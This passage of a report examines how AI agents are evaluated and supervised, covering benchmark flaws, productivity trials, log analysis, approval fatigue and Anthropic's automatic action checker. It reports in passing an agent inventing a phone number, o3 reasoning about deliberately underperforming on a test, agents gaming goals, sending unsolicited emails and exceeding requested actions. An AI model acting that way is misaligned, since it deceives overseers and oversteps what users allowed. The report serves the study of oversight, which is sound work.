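Success rates differed widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A team deciding what to delegate would learn little from the overall average.

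OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in ability alone. Such a change could have a large effect. In an invented example, the airline's agent completes 80% of simple requests and 10% of complicated ones. If 20% of its requests are simple, it succeeds 24% of the time. If staff learn what it is good at and half of its requests are simple, its success rate rises to 45%, although the agent hasn't changed.

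The bias can also run the other way, because people may give a better agent harder work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on. If some of those tasks were harder than earlier ones in the same time band, the rise in the success rate understates the improvement. Comparing the same kind of task in both months would reduce the problem. An airline could go further and send a random sample of requests to the agent, regardless of whether staff expect it to succeed.

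The results also depend on how success is defined and judged. For the September figures, an AI system classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. The figures may therefore omit work whose result is hard to judge, and an agent could do better or worse on that work. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The November estimates count only success without intervention and use an updated method, so the two reports' figures aren't directly comparable.

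*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, weighted by the time people would need. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work after a general instruction, with people supervising. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, so the higher figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents are more capable. The Rundown AI also reports that OpenAI's researchers, when interviewed, criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

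### What a randomised trial adds

An agent can complete many tasks and still save little time if people spend hours instructing it and correcting its work. The most direct way to measure the time saved is a randomized trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had sixteen experienced developers list 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

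The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. The result is outdated because the tools ran on models from early 2025, but it remains good evidence that people can be wrong about whether an AI tool is saving them time.

METR then ran a larger trial, and described its problems in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers returning from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the trial included too few of the tasks on which AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without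 AI, and many participants held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it.

That reluctance shows how much developers value the tools, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with them. A survey of 101 people at OpenAI has the same limitation. The median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. An airline could run a cleaner trial than METR's because its employees don't choose their customers. It could randomly assign each conversation to an employee with or without the agent, then compare the time taken and the number of wrong changes.

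### Reading the records behind a pass or a fail

The CRUX team found the made-up phone number only because they read the agent's records. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should always do this. They use "log analysis" to mean the systematic study of everything an agent received, did and produced, along with the grader's decision.

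A pass-or-fail score doesn't show whether an agent worked out how to fix a bug or found the finished fix in the project's history. When an agent fails, the cause may be a missing tool, a refusal or a grading error. One scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on a set of its own tasks. The score also doesn't show how much harm a failure did. A coding agent can score 0 for making a small syntax error or for deleting a whole branch of a project.

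Kirgis and colleagues applied the method to τ-bench's airline tasks, using the records of 13 models. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. Two language models then read the records, the policy and the answer key, without seeing the official result, and judged whether the agent should have passed. The researchers checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. The list by Cuadron and colleagues, which they came across only afterwards, has 24.

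Removing those 25 tasks raised average pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all five tries, from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of just 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing tasks that agents nearly always fail will raise any average, so the finding depends on how well the manual check distinguished faulty tasks from merely difficult ones.

The team then examined 13 of the remaining tasks, in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the rules, and counted how often the agent granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Both models are old, but the difference still matters to an airline, which loses more money when an agent hands out improper upgrades than when it refuses valid requests. Claudius's discounts suggest that real customers will soon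 find out whether an agent gives in to pressure.

How an agent succeeds at a test matters because the purpose of the test is to predict how it will do on later jobs. An agent that copied an existing fix has given little evidence that it can repair a bug nobody has fixed before. Some people object that a success counts however the agent achieved it, which is often true when judging a finished job.

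A more practical objection is that the records are so long that language models have to read them, and those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a specific behaviour in a finished record is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. They also recommend checking the model's labels against people's labels on records that nobody used when writing its instructions. Their reply is convincing for narrow questions, such as whether the agent issued a refund without approval, but weaker for broad ones, such as whether it did anything wrong.

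When a behaviour is rare, even a good model reading the records produces many false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that the airline's agent makes up a detail in 20 of 10,000 conversations, and the model catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the sound conversations. It will flag 18 real cases and about 100 false ones. Staff can read about 118 conversations, so the false alarms are tolerable. The two missed cases are worse, because nobody will look at them. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise anyone searching for rare incidents to focus on missing as few as possible. To estimate how common a behaviour is, an evaluator has to correct for both false alarms and missed cases.

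Even a better model would miss some problems when reading the records of an agent's run. A model told to look for improper refunds won't report a forgotten wheelchair request. The records also stop when the run does, so they won't show that a passenger later missed a connection. They may not contain everything the agent saw, because its instructions can come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider. Publishing the records, as the CRUX team did, at least lets other people look for different things.

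Reviewing a run afterwards is also too late to prevent harm. In AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch for such behaviour during the run.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research have all documented it. Tests are becoming harder to hide because capable models can recognise them from small clues and may have seen published descriptions of similar tests. The CRUX team decided to tell its agent that it was being tested.

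If an agent recognises a test of ability, a positive result is still mostly reliable. An agent that gets an app into the App Store has shown that it can do so. A negative result is less reliable, because a model might fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because performing too well would lead to a penalty. In some cases the model considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and the score would not show that it had considered this.

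Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the agent can recognise that it is being tested. If the airline's agent never issues an improper refund in testing, it may follow the rules everywhere or only when it detects a test. Bad behaviour is more informative, though the test itself can provoke it. The CRUX agent was told that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and the researchers suspect that this encouraged it to make up the phone number. An agent without such instructions might have asked for help.

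The records can help when a model's reasoning mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A company can also use its real conversations as evidence. The airline could compare how often its agent breaks a rule in tests and in live work, using requests of the same kind. A higher rate in live work would be a reason to distrust the test, although it could also be higher because real customers are more persistent.

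### One run, human help and repeatability

Most open-world evaluations have a sample of one, so critics can easily dismiss them as unscientific. A single success is enough to show that something is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it will happen. An agent that publishes an app in only one attempt out of ten still has a 10% chance of succeeding in a one-attempt study. Five successes in a row would be fairly strong evidence that an agent succeeds more than half the time, since an agent with a 50% success rate would manage that only about 3% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting results from repeated attempts, or success per dollar spent, wherever the budget allows.

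For the same reason, one run each can't rank two agents, and one failure doesn't show that a task is beyond an agent.

Human help raises a different problem because it can determine whether an agent succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment by Papailiopoulos and colleagues in which agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Two agents working alone failed and produced solutions that gamed the goal, but one of them succeeded with guidance from people. Reporting only that success would badly overstate what the agent could do unaided.

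Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to record when, why and how people intervened, so that readers can judge for themselves. Their count of one avoidable intervention depends on treating the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault, which they acknowledge was a judgement call. That choice is reasonable for a study of what the model can do, but a company planning to run the same system unattended would have to count the crash as a failure, since the work would stop until somebody restarted it.

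The objection about repeatability is the hardest to answer. Apple may change its forms, its reviewers may become stricter, and an agent that tries the task next year may find an account of CRUX #1 online. Other researchers can use the published records to check what happened, but they can't recreate the conditions. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of realism, because fixing the conditions is part of what makes benchmarks unlike real work.

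## How do people decide how much to leave to an agent?

An employee who works with the airline's agent decides many times a day whether to read its proposal, redo the work or let it go ahead. Pilots, ships' officers and factory operators have long made similar decisions about simpler machines, and psychologists and engineers have studied how they make them.

### Trust that matches what a system can do

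In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that someone or something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the person's behaviour, which can differ from their trust because it also depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence. An employee who distrusts the airline's agent may still accept its proposals when twelve customers are waiting.

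Both too much and too little trust in automation cause harm. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the first pattern misuse and the second disuse.

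For Lee and See, trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's ability. Calibration here describes a person's trust, not an agent's stated confidence. Trust should also vary with ability, from one function to another and over time. Suppose the airline's agent is excellent at date changes and poor at group bookings. An employee who trusts it equally with both will check too many date changes and too few group bookings, even if that level of trust is right on average.

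Judging how much to leave to an agent is harder than with an autopilot, which has a limited set of modes that pilots train on. An agent accepts almost any request, and nothing shows users which ones are beyond its ability. At OpenAI, agents' success rates ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the type of work. The supplier may also replace the model, which makes users' past experience a poor guide to what the agent can do.

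Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm without considering how rare the danger is, so most warnings are false and people stop using the system. An approval prompt works like an alarm that sounds for nearly every action. When people stop paying attention to this safeguard, they also over-rely on the agent.

Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask those people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators also lose skill through lack of practice, and an emergency demands more skill than usual.

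Operators in an industrial plant can compare a temperature with its target value. The supervisor of an agent that is reorganising a tour group's flights has no such target, so she has to work out what a good result would be. In other ways, her job is easier than theirs. She often wrote the request and knows what she meant, she can usually pause the work without danger, and the agent can ask her questions.

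### What people do after seeing a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied how people react to a machine's errors. Participants in five experiments forecast either the success of business students or the rank of American states by number of departing air passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Some had first seen how the model's earlier forecasts turned out.

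People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, although it was the better forecaster in every study. On the air-passenger task, people's average error was nearly twice the model's. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model forecast more accurately. Even those who did chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the smaller experiments this difference could have been due to chance. Seeing a person's mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

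Participants who hadn't seen the model's results were more confident in its forecasts than in the human ones. Similarly, in six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. People seem to begin with a favourable view of algorithms and lose confidence once they see errors.

A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) similarly found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. This caution may be more reasonable than abandoning the forecasting model. Dietvorst's participants could compare 10 or 15 forecasts with the right answers, while someone who gives an agent a new kind of task may have only one result to go on.

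People can also give an agent only part of the work. The airline's employee can leave date changes to the agent, edit its messages and handle group bookings herself, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to use either the model or the person for every paid forecast. The follow-up paper *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

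An error can make people less willing to rely on an agent only if they see it. An employee may stop trusting an agent as soon as it misquotes a fare in the chat, but if it drops wheelchair requests without any warning, the employee will keep trusting it until a passenger complains.

### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. The study, published in February, covers Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.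 (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

The two trends are compatible because approving and interrupting are alternative ways to supervise. People who review each action before it happens can object at the prompt, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while people who let it run can object only by interrupting it.

Interruptions can therefore rise while total supervision falls. In an invented example, a new employee at the airline reviews every proposal the agent makes. Over 100 conversations, he rejects ten proposals and interrupts the agent five times. A year later, he approves everything automatically and interrupts nine times per 100 conversations. He interrupts more often, but his total interventions have fallen from 15 to nine. That is enough only if the agent has improved and now needs no more than nine corrections.

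Anthropic's figures can't show which of these is happening, because they don't link the approvals to whether the actions were right. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but many had other causes. In a sample of 500,000, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

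The experienced users were also an unusual group. The study followed people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and those it disappointed had probably stopped using it.

Anthropic's data on its own staff come closer to showing that trust was deserved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees know Claude's limits better than most customers do.

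### What a 97% approval rate can prove

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. An undated earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. The approval rate alone can't show whether people read the prompts before approving them.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer catches an agent's mistakes. In an invented example, the airline's agent sends 1,000 approval prompts, 30 of which propose something wrong. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 approves 97% of the prompts, and so does one who rejects 30 correct proposals and lets all the wrong ones through.

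An approval rate helps show how well reviewers catch errors when someone has independently counted the wrong proposals. If a reviewer rejects 30 of 1,000 proposals and an audit finds that 100 of the 1,000 were wrong, the reviewer must have approved at least 70 wrong ones. Researchers can also plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch.

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but considers the 97% approval rate high enough to suggest that many users click by reflex. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, which shows they are willing to say no. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because a plan contains many choices a user might want to change, and rejecting it may just be a way of asking for a revision. Careful users would also reject a larger share of plans than commands if plans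 more often contained something they disliked.

The spread of standing permissions is better evidence that people want fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude run some commands without asking. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% had a rule that in effect did the same, such as permission to run any Python program. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

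People may have good reasons to approve an agent's actions automatically, such as working in an isolated copy where the agent can do little damage. They may also do it because they are tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what would happen. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

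A permission set in advance may also fail to fit a later context. Michael and Roesner give this warning in a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The airline's limit of $200 per change may be safe on a normal day but costly during a storm, when the agent could rebook thousands of passengers.

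Software that learns from people's past approvals may reproduce the ones they gave out of fatigue. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* predicted users' permission choices with 94.4% accuracy in its high-confidence predictions. That figure measures agreement with what people allow, which may differ from what they should allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

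Anthropic published its figures to explain a change to its product, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Since August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans have run in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Many users have therefore stopped working in the way the 97% describes.

### How developers supervise agents

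Usage records show what people clicked but not what they were thinking. For Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, the researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The developers described four forms of oversight:

- Before handing over a task, they set limits and wrote standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
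- They worked out a plan with the agent and divided the job into small pieces.
- They watched the agent work and stepped in if necessary.
- They reviewed and corrected the result.

The developers rarely watched an agent in real time, probably because their tasks were small enough to check afterwards. They noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. One developer found that an agent seldom recovered when she corrected it midway, so she would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. A person can therefore interrupt an agent without monitoring it closely, which complicates Anthropic's reading of its interruption figures.

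The developers talked most about reviewing the result, and they used rules of thumb to shorten it. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Each can fail in its own way:

| Rule of thumb | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| If the plan is good, the work is good | The agent may depart from the plan |
| If the tests pass, the code is correct | The tests may miss the fault, especially if the agent wrote them |
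| A quick look will reveal problems | An omission leaves nothing to notice |
| It is reasonable to trust the agent in an unfamiliar area | The person checks least where they are least able to spot an error |

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit". Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is a useful check if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents built on the same model may miss the same problems, as the shopkeeper Claudius and its manager did.

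A larger survey suggests that people don't adjust their trust to the task as much as Lee and See would advise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked 203 developers how they work with coding agents. The autonomy they allowed depended far more on the developer than on the activity. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of those actions may be harmless, but an action such as deleting a file may be impossible to undo, while code can be corrected before release. Developers stepped in mostly to correct a misunderstood task, and only occasionally to stop a risky action.

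### Correct work that people reject or redo

Undertrust is harder to notice than overtrust. An employee who rejects an agent's correct booking and redoes it by hand only makes the passenger wait a little longer, whereas approving a wrong booking leads to a complaint.

Bainbridge, writing about older automation, knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She also cites an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

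The evidence for agents is less direct. Anthropic argues that people give Claude less autonomy than it can handle. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours, yet only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that these figures aren't directly comparable, since the first measures a person's working time and the second measures the agent's running time. A user who needs the work to be right 95% of the time also has good reason to delegate shorter tasks.

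The developers in Dhanorkar's study often rechecked agents' work. After asking an agent to fix one fault, they felt they had to review all the code again, and one said she sometimes checked an agent's code more strictly than a colleague's. Much of this checking may have found nothing, but it wasn't clearly excessive, because agents sometimes made unnecessary changes elsewhere in the code.

Stanford's SALT Lab also found that people usually adapted Claude's output before using it, for example by fixing errors, adding knowledge that Claude lacked or rewriting something that was already good. The lab studied aggregated data that Anthropic provided on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May (Anthropic, 2026). It found little sign that people keep important work for themselves, since over half of the conversations involved delegating a consequential task.

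Measuring undertrust requires grading the work that people rejected, and none of these studies did that. People rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, but these rates don't show how many of the rejected proposals were sound. Anthropic has graded such rejections for its automated reviewer, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The airline could find out how many of its staff's rejections were mistakes by having experts judge a random sample of proposals without knowing which ones staff had rejected. In the earlier invented example, employees rejected 40 wrong changes and 30 correct ones, so 43% of their rejections were mistakes.

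Checking can also be excessive when the reviewer makes no mistakes at all. It pays only if

chance of an error × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs the airline $2 and catches 80% of errors, and each error caught saves $150. If the agent gets 5% of changes wrong, a check saves $6 on average. If the error rate falls to 1%, it saves $1.20, less than it costs. Employees would still find real errors now and then, so the checking would feel worthwhile. For a group booking where an error costs $5,000, the same check would save $40 on average even at the 1% error rate, far more than it costs.

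The calculation omits the value of practice. Employees who stop checking simple changes and no longer make them by hand may be slow and error-prone if the agent breaks down, as Bainbridge's operators were when they had to take over a plant.

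## When people check an agent's work, do they catch its errors?

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors an agent made, so nobody can count the ones that reviewers missed. A planted-error experiment gets around this. Researchers put a known error into an agent's work, give the work to someone to check, and record whether that person catches it. Two rates describe the result:

catch rate = planted errors caught / errors planted

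false-alarm rate = correct proposals rejected / correct proposals

Suppose the airline plants 20 wrong changes among 200 proposals (all figures for the airline are invented). One employee catches 16 of the wrong changes and rejects nine of the 180 correct proposals, so her catch rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 5%. A colleague catches 18 but also rejects 90 correct proposals, so his catch rate is 90% but his false-alarm rate is 50%, and half of the agent's correct work is sent back to be redone. The time spent checking also matters, because an employee who rebuilds every booking from scratch will find most errors but save the airline no time.

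### Silent defects in code that passed its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, used this method with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect and failed the automatic tests. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, so it passed the tests but broke a written requirement. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing the work over.

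The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high after a failure as after a success, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would reveal little. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect but not the other rated their checking as more thorough for the one they fixed, by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale.

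Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went to repairing the defect after they found it, so five more minutes of checking wouldn't necessarily have exposed the other defects.

The researchers also traced how far each attempt got:

| Where the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
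| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most people did check, but many of their checks could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the code had to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero.

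Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second half. They got better at recognising defects but were no more likely to make extra checks. Practice may explain some of the gain. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

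People may become less vigilant soon after they see an agent fail, according to a result that Dissanayake and colleagues call suggestive. When a silent defect came straight after an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and three more fixes would have raised it from 9% to 36%. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

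The 39% catch rate may not carry over to ordinary work. Four of every six tasks contained a defect, which probably made participants more suspicious than an airline employee who sees one wrong change in twenty. But participants may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because nothing depended on the code. One said the tasks didn't feel important enough to deserve much effort.

### Approving an agent's everyday actions

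Programmers can test code by running it, but people who approve an agent's actions often have only a short description to judge by. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* studied this kind of approval by having 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

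Thirty-four of the participants approved or rejected each action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They took 142 seconds in total, or eight seconds per action.

Approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake. Nearly 90% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the share of unrequested actions blocked rises to 68%.

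Another 35 participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. People who choose "ask" more often may also be more willing to say yes, so the rules may not have caused the difference.

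### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a much larger experiment to compare human approval with the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to code in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

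The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. With samples this large, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way, so it can't explain the gap. The design does limit what the gap means:

- Each tester saw only one dangerous command. The result therefore doesn't show whether a few careful people would catch nearly all such commands or whether everyone catches a few. In the first case, a company could solve much of the problem by choosing its reviewers well.
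- The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. People protecting their own work would probably look harder, though nobody has measured how much harder.
- Anthropic was testing its own product. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which is the kind the check is built to block. A subtler error, such as a correct command run on the wrong customer's record, might narrow the gap.

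People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. The decline fits older research on vigilance. But since each tester saw only one planted command, the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

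The catch rate was also far below the 60% in the study of everyday actions. In that study, participants read plain descriptions of actions, more than a third of which were unrequested. Anthropic's testers had to notice one technical command among dozens of harmless ones while trying to get some coding done, which is closer to how people use a coding agent.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, their share of serious cases would be lower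 even if auto mode were no safer.

### How often the automatic check is wrong

Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the check in the tester experiment, where a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The closest figure comes from the earlier test on its employees' agents, in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. According to Anthropic, a fast filter first blocks anything doubtful, which on its own would stop 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower stage then uses reasoning to review the blocked actions and releases most of them.

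The slower stage also lets some dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using the check to replace careful human review where mistakes would do serious harm.

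The company has revised the check since that test, so the 89% detection rate and the 0.4% false-alarm rate may not describe the same version. Suppose they do, and that one in every 1,000 actions is dangerous (a rate made up for illustration). Out of 100,000 actions, the check would block 89 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. The mistaken blocks do little harm while the agent can find another way to do the job, but a person asked to review each block would see mostly false alarms.

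### What two checks catch together

A natural response is to use both the automatic check and a person. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows from the totals:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
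| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5%. If either one could stop a command, 110 would still get through:

combined catch rate = 1 − (110 / 1,053) = 89.6%

Adding the person therefore raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 missed commands, or about 16, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%. The gain is small mainly because the testers caught so few commands overall, and partly because the two tended to miss the same ones.

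Overlap in the errors that two checks miss matters more when both checks are good. Suppose the airline's agent makes 50 errors, and an employee and a checking model each catch 80% of them. The model misses ten. If the employee's misses are independent of the model's, the employee catches eight of those ten and two errors remain. If the ten are harder than average and the employee catches only four, six remain. If the employee and the model miss exactly the same errors, all ten remain.

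Two checks tend to miss the same errors when they rely on the same evidence. If the employee and the model both read only the agent's summary of a booking change, neither can notice a wheelchair request that the summary leaves out. Several participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues asked the coding agent to check its own code or write tests for it. This can help, but an agent that overlooked refunds when writing the code may overlook them again when testing it.

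People add more when they check different things than the agents do. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a team of agents and one person running experiments at an X-ray facility. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. In two of the three experiments, the person caught about as many errors made by other team members as the lead agent did. These figures cover only errors that somebody caught, so they don't show how many the whole team missed.

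Who makes the final decision also matters. The 89.6% figure applies only if either the person or the check can stop a command. In the study of everyday actions, a third group of 44 participants had a model that approved some actions automatically and referred the others to them. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of those referrals. A company that lets staff overrule a check needs to measure how often they do so wrongly.

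### Which displays help people find errors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that reviewing an agent's output alone does not reliably catch its errors. One alternative is to show people how the agent reached its result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and displays each step with screenshots and summaries.

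With that standard display, people missed small errors that changed the answer. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it. Three people noticed the guess, but none of them reached the right answer.

The researchers then designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written explanation linked its claims to screenshots. The last design, a specification, listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants used each one to judge two wrong answers and one right one:

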